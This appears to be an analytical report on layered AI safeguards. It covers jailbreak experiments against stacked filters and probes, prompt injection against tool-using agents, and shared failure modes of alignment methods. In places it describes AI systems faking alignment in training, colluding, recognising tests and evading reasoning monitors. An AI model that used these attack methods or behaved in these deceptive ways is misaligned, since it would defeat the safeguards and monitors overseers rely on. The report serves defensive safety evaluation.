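Alotaibi and Ahmed tested an automated attack on two models: Vicuna-7B, which refuses relatively little, and Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses readily. The attack tried to get each model to help with 100 harmful goals, adapting its prompts to whichever layer or stack it faced. They ran it three times with different random choices, so most of the success rates below come from 300 attempts. These rates are for Vicuna unless Llama 2 is named.

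### Three questions about failing together

A developer who asks whether layers fail together could mean any of three things, and each needs its own test.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker achieve the same harmful goals past each layer? | Attack each layer separately and compare the goals achieved |
| Do two layers miss the same prompt? | Give both layers the same prompts |
| What gets through the assembled stack? | Attack all the layers while they run together |

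Suppose an attacker can achieve the same goal with prompt A, which gets past the guard, or prompt B, which gets past a probe. If the probe blocks A and the guard blocks B, neither prompt gets past both layers. A test that checks each layer separately would therefore make the pair look weaker than it is on those prompts.

Testing both layers on prompts A and B would then suggest that the pair is secure. That could also be wrong, because an attacker who works against both layers at once might find a prompt C that gets past them both. Only a test that attacks the running stack can reveal this and include any interference between the layers. The attack success rate against the whole stack in that test is the assembled-stack residual.

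A φ calculated from separate attacks can't go into the formula for two correlated layers, which requires both to receive the same prompts.

### Two attacks on a model with no safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed first compared which goals the attack achieved against each layer. For the 15 pairs of layers without the guard, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On their own, these figures look like strong evidence that the layers share weaknesses.

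As a control, the researchers also ran the attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguards and compared which goals each run achieved. The three comparisons gave φ values of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, averaging 0.62. Because there were no safeguards, this agreement must come from the goals, the model, the attack and the grading.

Five of the 15 pairs had φ values above the control's 0.62, and ten were below it. The highest value was 0.65, for the two probes, which read the same model and learned from the same examples. That is only 0.03 above the control, whose own three values differed by 0.09, so no pair's failures were clearly more correlated than the results of two attack runs with no safeguard in place. The six pairs that include the guard had φ values between 0.01 and 0.11, but mainly because the guard stopped almost everything and left few successes to compare.

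The layers still tend to fail together, since a φ of 0.6 is far from 0. But the experiment does not show that similarities between the layers cause these shared failures. A developer who used these φ values to pick the most diverse pair would mostly be choosing based on noise.

Much of the agreement comes from the difficulty of the goals, as in the earlier example of crude and skilful attacks. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the attack achieved each goal against the unguarded model, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell 71 percent, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama 2 it fell only 34 percent, from 0.285 to 0.187. The share explained by difficulty changes with the model, so a developer can't rely on someone else's measurements of it.

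The control also worked badly on Llama 2. The attack achieved only about 15 of the 100 goals there, compared with 74 on Vicuna, so a few lucky successes could change φ a lot. The three control values were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. With only the first two runs, the researchers would have concluded that no pair exceeded the control of 0.50. The third run showed that the control was too unstable to support any conclusion.

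These details weaken the comparison with Yang's pairs of LLM judges. The range Yang cites for it, 0.30 to 0.75, matches an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper, in which attacks on different layers could share the same random choices. This flaw made the layers look more alike than they were. Yang also gave every judge the same actions, while the cited range comes from separate attacks on each layer. The two sets of numbers measure different things, so their similarity is little evidence of a shared cause.

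### Seven layers facing the same prompts

To see whether the layers miss the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 100 prompts from the attack on each of the seven layers and 100 from the attack on the unguarded model. They then tested every layer on all 800.

Four of the seven layers did almost nothing against this attacker. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked no prompts, the anomaly filter blocked 7 and the middle probe blocked 30. The guard blocked 786. Because the likelihood filter and the early probe passed on the model's own answers, their results were identical to those of the unguarded model. This gave the pair a φ of 1, which is normally a sign of complete overlap.

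A developer could easily miss this weakness, because the same filters can look excellent in other tests. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts from an attack that did not adapt, but none of 100 from the attack that did. The middle probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests and none of the adapted ones.

A high block rate doesn't prove that a layer adds protection. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its φ with the unguarded model was 0.97, so nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The anomaly filter blocked 295, but its φ with the unguarded model was 0.52, so it did stop prompts that would have worked. Karne's monitors had the same problem as the probe, because they mostly caught requests that the model already refused. An easy way to detect this problem is to test the unguarded model on the same prompts.

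### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked six stacks on Vicuna and repeated the test on Llama 2 with the two largest. The prediction in this table is the share of goals for which the attack got past every layer in the stack when it faced each one alone.

| Stack | Attacks that got through | Predicted from separate attacks | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
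| Six layers, without the guard | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly filter | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |
| Llama 2, all seven layers | 0% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Llama 2, six layers without the guard | 6% | 1% | 5% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six layers without the guard did better together than the best of them alone, letting through 57 percent of attacks instead of 65 percent. The expected improvement based on the separate tests was 17 percentage points, but the actual improvement was seven. Adding the six weaker layers to the guard reduced successful attacks from nine in 300 to seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Llama 2, the full stack stopped all 300 attempts, which is compatible with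 a true attack success rate of up to about 1 percent.

Multiplying the attack success rates for the six layers separately would have given a prediction much further off, at 14 percent, a quarter of the measured figure. The main problem is that the attack fails on about a quarter of the goals even with no safeguards, and multiplication counts those failures again for every layer. Six layers that did nothing would each appear to stop 26 percent of attacks, and multiplying their rates would predict that only 16 percent got through.

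Alotaibi and Ahmed's prediction avoids that mistake but was still too optimistic for every stack where it could have been wrong. They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers. Most of it may have a simpler explanation. The prediction counts a goal as achieved only if several separate attacks all succeeded, and each attack depends partly on luck.

The control gives an estimate of how much luck matters. Against unguarded Vicuna, the attack achieves 74 percent of the goals. With a φ of 0.62 between runs, it would achieve only about 67 percent of them in both of two runs. Counting only the goals achieved in both runs therefore lowers the figure by seven points even with no layers to interact, and the gaps for the four pairs are only seven to nine points. Interaction is especially unlikely to explain the gaps for the two text filters, which blocked almost none of the attack's prompts.

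Luck has a larger effect with six layers, because six separate attacks have to succeed. According to the researchers' statistical model of difficulty, six runs against unguarded Vicuna would all achieve the same goal a little under half the time, close to the 47 percent they predicted for the six-layer stack.

The prediction is too optimistic whatever the reason, so developers shouldn't rely on it. But the gap doesn't show that combining the layers weakened them. The comparison with the best single layer is more informative because both figures come from the same number of attempts at each goal. It suggests that adding a second layer didn't help in these pairs and that using six layers helped a little.

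### A different attack changes which layer looks best

The guard provided nearly all of the full stack's strength. To check whether that depended on the attack, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the layers separately against a second automated attack that works differently. It typically tried 24 prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the first.

| Layer around Vicuna | Success of the first attack | Success of the second attack |
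|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard | 3% | 19% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% |

The second attack was less successful against everything except the guard, which it got past six times as often, an increase its smaller budget can't explain. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard still stopped 81 percent of these attempts, but 78 percent failed without any safeguard. The guard therefore added very little against the second attack alone.

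The priming prompt, by contrast, was useless against the first attack but was the best layer against the second. A developer who had run only the first test would have kept the guard and might have dropped the priming prompt, especially because the prompt causes so many false refusals.

A real attacker could use both methods. By the researchers' counts, at least one of the two attacks got past the guard in 21 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent each for the priming prompt and the unguarded model. The guard is therefore still by far the best single layer against an attacker who can switch, although 21 percent is much higher than 3 percent.

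The full stack's 2 percent residual was measured only against the first attack. The stack might also do well against the second, since it includes the priming prompt as well as the guard, but the results for separate layers can't show whether it would. Under both attacks, no pair of layers had failures that were clearly more correlated than those of two runs against the unguarded model. That control correlation was only 0.30 for the second attack, so a φ of 0.5 would have meant something quite different there than under the first.

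### False refusals and how layers interfere

The stack also refused harmless prompts much more often than the separate tests suggested. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless prompts, each a counterpart to one of the harmful goals. Vicuna alone refused 8 of them. Refusals rose to 26 with the guard or the middle probe, and to 39 with the priming prompt.

When the layers were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one layer. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. Compared with the guard alone, the full stack raised false refusals from 26 to 83 percent while reducing successful attacks from 3 to 2 percent. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the predicted refusal rate based on separate tests was 90 percent, but the stack refused 398 (99.5 percent).

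Here, interference between the layers is a much better explanation than luck. No attack was searching for harmless prompts that the stack would refuse, and the figure of 83 was the same in all three runs. The filters and the guard only decide whether to let something through, but the priming prompt and the aggregator change what the model receives. The model may answer a prompt when it is only given the extra instruction, or when the prompt is only altered, but refuse when both changes apply. The probes then read internal activity that the other layers have changed. The guard isn't needed for this effect, since the stack without it also had more false refusals than predicted, at 82 percent instead of 56 percent.

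Overlap between the seven layers' refusals would have helped harmless users, but the interference cancelled that benefit. If the layers had refused prompts independently, 81 percent of harmless prompts would have been refused by at least one layer, instead of 60 percent.

An 83 percent rate is not typical of commercial safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's system raised refusals by only 0.38 percent on a sample of 5,000 real conversations with Claude. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests, which real conversations rarely do. Anthropic's classifiers also form a different kind of stack. The 83 percent figure is best read as a warning about what can happen when layers change each other's inputs, not as a forecast for every seven-layer stack.

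Layers that rarely act can't interfere much. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four safeguards for AI agents with long-term memory, where an attacker might plant false information for the agent to retrieve later. The tests used ordinary conversations without any attacks. With all four safeguards running, the agent used 4.5 percent more tokens than it did unprotected and showed no detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a point or two.

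However, two of the four layers never blocked anything, one of them because it checked where each message came from and the test conversations didn't record that. A third blocked 9 of 2,250 messages. The fourth checked memories as the agent retrieved them, and when it ran alone it withheld at least one memory from 15 percent of the questions. A reviewer found a good reason for only 2 of 50 of these decisions. Accuracy hardly changed because the agent often didn't need the missing memory. These results show that a stack can have little effect on accuracy when it has little to do, but the layers might still interfere under attack, when they would act much more often.

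### Small models and automated grading

Alotaibi and Ahmed's two target models date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters each. They are much weaker than the commercial models of 2026, and the researchers don't claim that their results apply to those. The researchers also tested only one set of seven layers in one order, and four of the seven barely responded to the main attack. Adding layers could help more in a stack with stronger layers.

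Stronger layers are harder to study with this method, because measuring a correlation requires failures to compare and a layer that almost never fails provides too few. The guard had too few failures on both models, as did the full stack on Llama 2. The method is therefore least informative about strong stacks, which are the ones developers mostly want to know about.

The attack success rates also depend on the language model that graded the answers. When it graded the same answer twice, its verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7 percent of cases. A second grading model gave the same verdict as the first on 78 to 87 percent of answers. One of the researchers then judged 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, without seeing the grades, and counted 494 as successful attacks, compared with 402 under the automated grades.

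Errors of this size are too small to explain the difference between 3 percent with the guard and 74 percent without it. They matter more for the seven-point difference between the six-layer stack and its best single layer. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used human judgements wherever they had them, success rates for the separate layers rose by up to six points. The control fell from 0.62 to 0.59, and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it, so the conclusion about pairs stayed the same.

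These rates also depend on how many prompts the attacker can try. An attack that failed after 720 prompts might have succeeded after 10,000, and a skilled person might find an attack that neither automated method would. The measured rates are best treated as lower bounds on what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

### Stacks around newer AI agents

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. It tested 13 safeguards for tool-using AI agents in 65 combinations of one to four layers, and also tested an agent with no safeguards. The attacks were prompt injections in material that the agent reads while working for a legitimate user. Most tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

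One of the stacks has two layers, one that marks where outside material begins and ends and one that limits which tools the agent can use. Another has four: one marks outside material, two clean it and one checks the agent's proposed actions.

| Measure | No safeguards | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of fixed attacks | 13.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Success of attacks tailored to the stack | – | 8% | 8% |
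| Harmless tasks completed | 80% | 77.5% | 5% |

The four-layer stack stopped every fixed attack, but its agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, and an agent that does so little is hard to hijack. When Chen and colleagues tailored the attacks to each stack, the larger stack lost its small advantage. The attack success rate against a third stack, with two layers, rose from 0 to 11 percent.

Each stack faced only 100 tailored attacks, so a measured success rate of 8 percent could mean a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent. The attacks also differed in strength. Without safeguards, those designed for the two-layer stack succeeded 18 percent of the time, those for the four-layer stack 14 percent, and those for the third stack 44 percent. The third stack therefore prevented the largest share of attacks even though it let through the most. The 8 percent rate measured for both the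 two-layer and four-layer stacks doesn't prove that they are equally strong, but it gives no sign that the two extra layers helped.

Chen and colleagues also worked out why the four-layer stack failed at 38 of the 40 harmless tasks. Six of the failures also occurred with one of its layers alone, thirty came from interactions between layers, and two had an unclear cause. They identified three general causes from these failures and from tests of other combinations of layers.

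A layer can remove information that another layer needs. In one example, an agent had to post a message to the channel with the most members. It looked up the membership lists, but these never reached the layer that checks actions. That layer blocked the message because it couldn't confirm that the agent had chosen the right channel. Sending it the lists solved the problem.

Layers can also run in the wrong order. A cleaning layer normally ignored very short text, but a marking layer ran first and made the text longer. When the agent had to copy the title "Help me", the cleaner treated "Help" as an instruction and deleted it, leaving only "me". Running the cleaner first preserved the title.

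The third cause is that a layer acts on things it should leave alone. The marking layer added characters to a file's ID, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. Excluding IDs from marking fixed this.

Repairs like these can recover some of the lost usefulness. When Chen and colleagues preserved information about where each piece of text came from, the four-layer stack completed 35 percent of harmless tasks instead of 5 percent, still far fewer than the two-layer stack, and still no fixed attack succeeded. The repaired agent also resumed changing outside data in some attacked runs, which it must do to be useful. The original stack's perfect score against fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence about how a repaired version would do against tailored ones.

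The stacks ranked in the same order of usefulness with two other models, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 0.8 percent of the fixed attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro even without safeguards, so researchers will increasingly need tailored attacks to compare stacks around the strongest models.

### Why fixed attacks make depth look better

Other recent tests are much more favourable to stacks. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared combinations of 15 safeguards and recommended three. These cut the success of five attacks by 87 to 97 percent on the older models used to choose them, and by 85 to 100 percent on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The three combinations wrongly blocked 1 to 8 percent of 250 harmless prompts, many of them chosen to look suspicious.

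Their results also show that adding layers helps. The best single input filter in the trial cut attack success to 20 percent of its original level. Adding a second filter reduced this to 13 percent, and a third to 6 percent. If the three had failed independently, about 3 percent would have remained, roughly half the observed figure. Frei found similar gaps among network security products.

Luo and Han's filters were better chosen than the layers in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, which probably explains part of the difference. The attackers were also different. Luo and Han selected attacks that worked well against models with no safeguards, and they acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at particular defences. They also chose the best safeguards for each stage separately, without modelling how the stages interact, but they measured the final combinations as a whole.

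In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues report the similarly encouraging finding that nearly every attack they evaluated could be detected by at least one safety filter. Many published attacks were developed against models alone, so they are much less effective when filters are added. This is good evidence that filters stop attackers who reuse published methods, but it doesn't show how well filters work against attackers who develop methods to evade them.

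Safeguards do much worse against attackers who adapt. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of 12 recently published defences. Most of those tests were of individual defences, but stacks can fail just as suddenly. In *STACK*, researchers from the non-profit FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute built a pipeline of safeguards and tested it on a set of dangerous requests. No conventional attacks succeeded, but 71 percent did when the researchers attacked the pipeline in stages. This fits the models in which learning makes an attacker's effort add up across layers instead of multiplying.

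## Estimates that rest on judgement: shared failure modes and safety cases

Measuring a joint miss rate means counting failures, and some safeguards provide almost none. A developer trains a flagship model once, so it can't observe how often two training methods fail together. Audits are too rare to give a rate, and the worst catastrophes that a stack should prevent have never happened. For these safeguards, people have to work out what could make each one fail and then check which causes apply to more than one.

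### Seven methods and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai did this for seven ways of making AI systems safe through training or design. The most familiar is human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. AI feedback replaces those people with a model that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.

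The other three methods differ more from ordinary training. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains those AIs on the combined results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own.

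The table gives Dung and Mai's verdicts on which conditions could defeat which methods.

| Condition | Vulnerable methods | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the method's cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
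| AIs collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | – |

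AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and human feedback to five of those six. If these conditions cause most failures, a developer who uses all three methods has little more protection than one who uses only the best of them. Representation engineering and Scientist AI have no condition in common. Debate and representation engineering share only poor generalisation, the most widespread condition.

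Dung and Mai conclude that relying on the three feedback methods alone is very risky. They want more research on combining debate with representation engineering. They also suggest that publicly funded projects develop Scientist AI, because a private company that paid its high cost might fall behind competitors. They argue that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

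Dung and Mai reached each verdict by argument and ran no experiments. Some of their arguments are strong, such as the point that AIs can't collude to corrupt human feedback when people provide all of it. Others rest on analogy. For example, they consider AI feedback vulnerable to misbehaviour from narrow training mainly because it changes a model in much the same way as human feedback does. That is plausible, but it assumes some of the overlap they set out to assess.

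Dung and Mai's written reasons also don't always match their table. They write that the AIs in iterated amplification might deceive people or collude, but in the table they mark the method as safe from both. If the written reasons are right, the method has four failure modes instead of two, and Dung and Mai would have less reason to call it one of the two most promising.

Cost differs from the other six problems because it can stop a developer from using a method at all, rather than making the method fail. Costs also add up, so a developer might be able to afford any one of several methods but not all of them. Some methods may not combine at all. Dung and Mai point out that debate and iterated amplification assume a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, whereas developers now teach most abilities first. Nobody has established whether Scientist AI can fit into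 current training either, so the methods that share the fewest failure modes may be the hardest to combine.

### How much a shared weakness matters

Dung and Mai count a condition as a failure mode of a method if it creates a non-negligible chance that the method fails. Two methods can therefore share a failure mode, and one can still work when the other fails.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that models learn early to fake good behaviour, and that each of two methods fails 2 percent of the time if they don't learn this. If faking makes each method fail half the time, independently, then one method alone fails 6.8 percent of the time and both fail 2.5 percent of the time, so the second method is well worth having. If faking always defeats both, one method fails 11.8 percent of the time and both fail 10.0 percent of the time, so the second adds very little. Dung and Mai's table does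 not distinguish between these two cases.

Their analysis is most useful for finding possible common causes, which a developer can then try to remove. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI does something similar by training its classifiers separately from the model's refusals of dangerous biology requests, in order "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training removes one possible cause of shared failures, but another remains because some requests are hard for any safeguard to recognise. Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately, and their programs still failed on some of the same inputs.

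### An adversary who combines weaknesses

An intelligent adversary can exploit two unrelated weaknesses at once. Suppose a filter and a monitor have a failure correlation of 0 on ordinary test cases. An attacker who finds one trick for the filter and another for the monitor can put both into the same request, and the two layers will fail together every time. Critics of this kind of analysis conclude that correlation between failure modes matters little against such an attacker.

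Diverse layers still help against an adversary, because the attacker has to find a separate trick for each one. If each trick takes 20 hours to find, two similar layers that share a weakness hold for 20 hours and two diverse layers hold for 40. Diversity helps here by adding to the attacker's work rather than by making it less likely that both layers fail by chance.

Whether the extra time needed to break diverse layers is enough depends on the attacker. An amateur with 30 hours would break the similar pair but give up on the diverse one. A government team with 2,000 hours could break even ten diverse layers, at 20 hours each, in a tenth of its time. A single layer that takes 5,000 hours to break would protect better against that team, but nobody knows how to build one.

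The objection is most serious when the adversary is the model itself. Dung and Mai include deception and collusion among their seven conditions, but they treat each as present or absent, whereas a deceptive model could choose when to misbehave and which safeguards to work around. OpenAI relies mainly on Astra's good behaviour and monitors its written reasoning as a further layer. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors in tests that instructed it to, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. A model with bad aims would defeat the main layer and have a motive to defeat the monitor, so the two layers share a cause of failure even though they work differently.

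OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which someone told the model to evade monitoring, and in its other tests Astra behaved better than its predecessor. The tests are therefore better evidence of whether the monitors would still work after the main layer failed than of how likely that failure is.

### When another layer is a bad idea

People may neglect a layer because they count on the others, even when the layers are diverse. Suppose a team running a single layer would keep its miss rate to 10 percent, but with three layers each team relaxes and lets its miss rate rise to 25 percent. If the layers fail independently, the stack misses 1.6 percent, which is far more than the 0.1 percent that careful teams would achieve but still less than one careful layer would miss. The stack would lose its whole advantage over that single layer if each team's miss rate rose to 46 percent. If the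 layers' failures overlap completely, the stack misses 25 percent and is much worse than the single careful layer.

Neglecting a layer is therefore most dangerous when people also overestimate how independent the layers are. One remedy is to require each layer to meet a standard on its own. OpenAI runs its main safety evaluations on Astra without the surrounding filters, so that good filters can't mask bad behaviour by the model.

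A whole research field can neglect a problem, just as a company can. If making very capable AI reliably share people's aims looks too hard, researchers may work on many smaller safeguards and leave the central problem to others. All of those safeguards might then depend on a problem that nobody has solved.

Extra layers also make a stack harder to understand. A reviewer can check every step of one short, strong argument for safety, but may struggle with six vague ones and the interactions between them. This counts in favour of simple systems, but it doesn't justify relying on a single argument. Suppose the chance of a disaster is one in a million if an argument is correct and 10 percent if it contains a mistake, and there is a 1 percent chance that it does. The overall chance of a disaster is then about one in a thousand. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible mistake, and a second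 layer that doesn't depend on the argument can reduce that risk.

A developer with very few resources may have no good way to divide them among safeguards. For example, one engineer who splits a year among five safeguards may finish none.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case combines judgements like these into one structured argument, where others can inspect them. Clymer and colleagues wrote an example for an imaginary AI assistant that could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less than a threshold amount of expected harm per year.

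The argument has three main claims. The first is that the assistant can add that much harm only by helping amateurs along one path. The second is that the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the harm on that path below the threshold. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place as long as the assistant is available. The first claim matters as much as the other two, because an overlooked path would let attackers avoid everything the developer measured.

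The measurements begin with a red team, which the developer pays to try to get past the safeguards. Experts write requests that represent what a real attacker would need. The red team tries to get useful answers, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). The result for each tester is a curve of requests answered against hours spent. The testers attack all the layers except account bans together, so the developer doesn't need to estimate correlations between the filters.

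The curve is useful only if the red team is at least as good as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers with a record of evading safeguards, at least as many resources as an amateur, and large rewards for success. The testers shouldn't own shares in the company, since they would profit from failing. The developer also mustn't train the safeguards on the testers' attacks, because the safeguards might then do well only against those testers. The exception is the same patching that real attackers would face.

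A risk model then converts hours into harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

Safeguards reduce the chance of success by using up an attacker's time. If an amateur could make r requests in t hours without safeguards, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes E(r) hours, then the amateur's chance of success after t + E(r) hours with safeguards is the same as after t hours without them. The developer averages this chance over the amounts of time attackers are willing to spend, and subtracts the harm expected if the assistant didn't exist.

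### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Attackers make ten attempts a year, and each success does $1 billion of damage. Sixty percent of attackers will spend 200 hours, 30 percent will spend 500 and 10 percent will spend 1,000, for an average of 370 hours. Each 100 hours of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant, and 1 percentage point with an assistant that has no safeguards. Attackers make one request for every ten hours of work. The threshold is $50 million of added harm a year.

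| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected harm per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.37% | $37 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 3.7% | $370 million | $333 million |
| Evasion takes 40 hours once, then works for every request | 3.3% | $330 million | $293 million |
| Evasion takes 40 hours for each request | 0.74% | $74 million | $37 million |
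| Evasion takes 90 hours for each request | 0.37% | $37 million | $0 |

The safeguards take 40 hours to beat in both the third and fourth rows, but only the fourth meets the threshold. An attacker who can reuse a method spends those 40 hours once, which is a small part of a project that lasts hundreds of hours. The developer has to make the attacker spend that time repeatedly, for example by finding and patching each method soon after its first use. The hours needed to break a system are therefore a poor guide to risk without information about how long the break lasts.

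Most of the inputs to this calculation are guesses.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement |
| Time that attackers will spend | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without safeguards | Expert judgement, using tests of the model's abilities |
| Requests per hour | Expert judgement, using the same tests |
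| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team measurements, adjusted and extrapolated |

If there are actually 20 attempts a year instead of the ten the experts estimated, the assistant in the fourth row adds $74 million of harm and fails, even though the red team's results are the same. In the last row, evasion takes 90 hours per request, which uses up all the time the assistant saves, so the assistant adds no harm regardless of the number of attempts or the damage each one does. The safety case is strongest when the measured effort is so large that the result doesn't depend on guesses about attempts and damage.

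### Keeping the estimate up to date

The developer's red team has to keep working after release because a much larger group of people then starts looking for weaknesses. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer also pays outsiders who report ways past the safeguards, and buys such methods on the black market when the price falls to what an amateur might pay. Each discovery changes the curve and therefore the risk estimate. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

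In 2026, a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent) prompted US export controls, and Anthropic had to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. This figure is evidence that the repair worked against a known technique, but it is not an estimate of how well the safeguards will work against the next one.

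Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Some of its assumptions are false, including that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. They argue that a developer can choose assumptions that overstate the risk, but acknowledge that too much caution would produce constant false alarms. The approach also works badly for harms that need only a few answers.

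### When the evidence is itself a stack

Developers' published risk arguments can rely on words where Clymer and colleagues use numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and an alignment assessment.

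The conclusion is stronger than any of the four supporting claims, which is justified only if their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose a misaligned model would pass each of two checks 20 percent of the time. If the checks are independent, it would pass both 4 percent of the time. If it passes by recognising that it is being tested, it may pass both 20 percent of the time, and the second check adds no information. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Shared failures can weaken combined evidence just as they weaken combined safeguards, but people are less likely to look for them in evidence.

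### Hours and attempts

Published figures on the effort needed to break real systems have improved since 2024, but they measure different things. The table draws on the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, The Decoder's account of the institute's later test of GPT-5.5, and SC Media's report of figures from Anthropic's Fable 5 system card. A universal jailbreak is one that works across a range of harmful requests.

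| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, biological misuse, earlier model | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| UK institute, biological misuse, model released six months later | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| UK institute, cyber misuse, GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Public bounty, Fable 5 | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two for specific tasks |
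| Private bounty, Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Outside firm, Fable 5's safeguards around another model | 20 hours | No success |

The roughly fortyfold rise from ten minutes to seven hours followed the addition of several layers of safeguards. But by late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Progress was also uneven, as Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. The institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and attributes the gains to the effort companies put into safeguards.

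Six or seven hours is how long experts took, and the institute expects an amateur to need far longer. In the worked example above, a universal jailbreak that takes six hours and keeps working would reduce expected harm by less than 2 percent. If an amateur took 60 hours instead, the reduction would be 16 percent. Patching would add most of the protection in this example. If the developer also patched each method after one answered request, so that the attacker had to work another 60 hours each time, the reduction would be 86 percent.

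The Fable 5 bounties ended without a universal jailbreak, so they give only a lower limit on the effort needed to find one. A thousand hours without one is compatible with a true rate of up to about three per thousand hours of similar work. At that rate, ten thousand people who each spent an hour could find 30. The public bounty also averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts must have been automated or very quick, and they may be weak evidence of what a patient expert could do.

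Independent testers have since reported better results too. The non-profit FAR.AI tested four models under the same conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, but it broke the other two models. The cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold, so a general statement about AI safeguards can be badly wrong about a particular product.

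For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that one part of its automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks, which it then addressed. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though OpenAI told them which stage of the stack had blocked each attempt. Ordinary attackers get less help than that, which makes the result more impressive. But GPU-hours can't be converted into expert hours, and a company that counts only jailbreaks above a certain severity will report fewer. Anthropic points out that developers have no agreed scale for severity.

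A model without a universal jailbreak can also still answer some harmful requests. SecureBio, an outside group, tested Astra on biology requests that SecureBio thought the safeguards should refuse. The safeguards refused 82.9 percent of them, compared with 66.2 percent for the previous model, but the share of harmless requests they allowed fell from 99 to 95.3 percent. SecureBio had noted that the answers the previous model did give varied in how risky they were.

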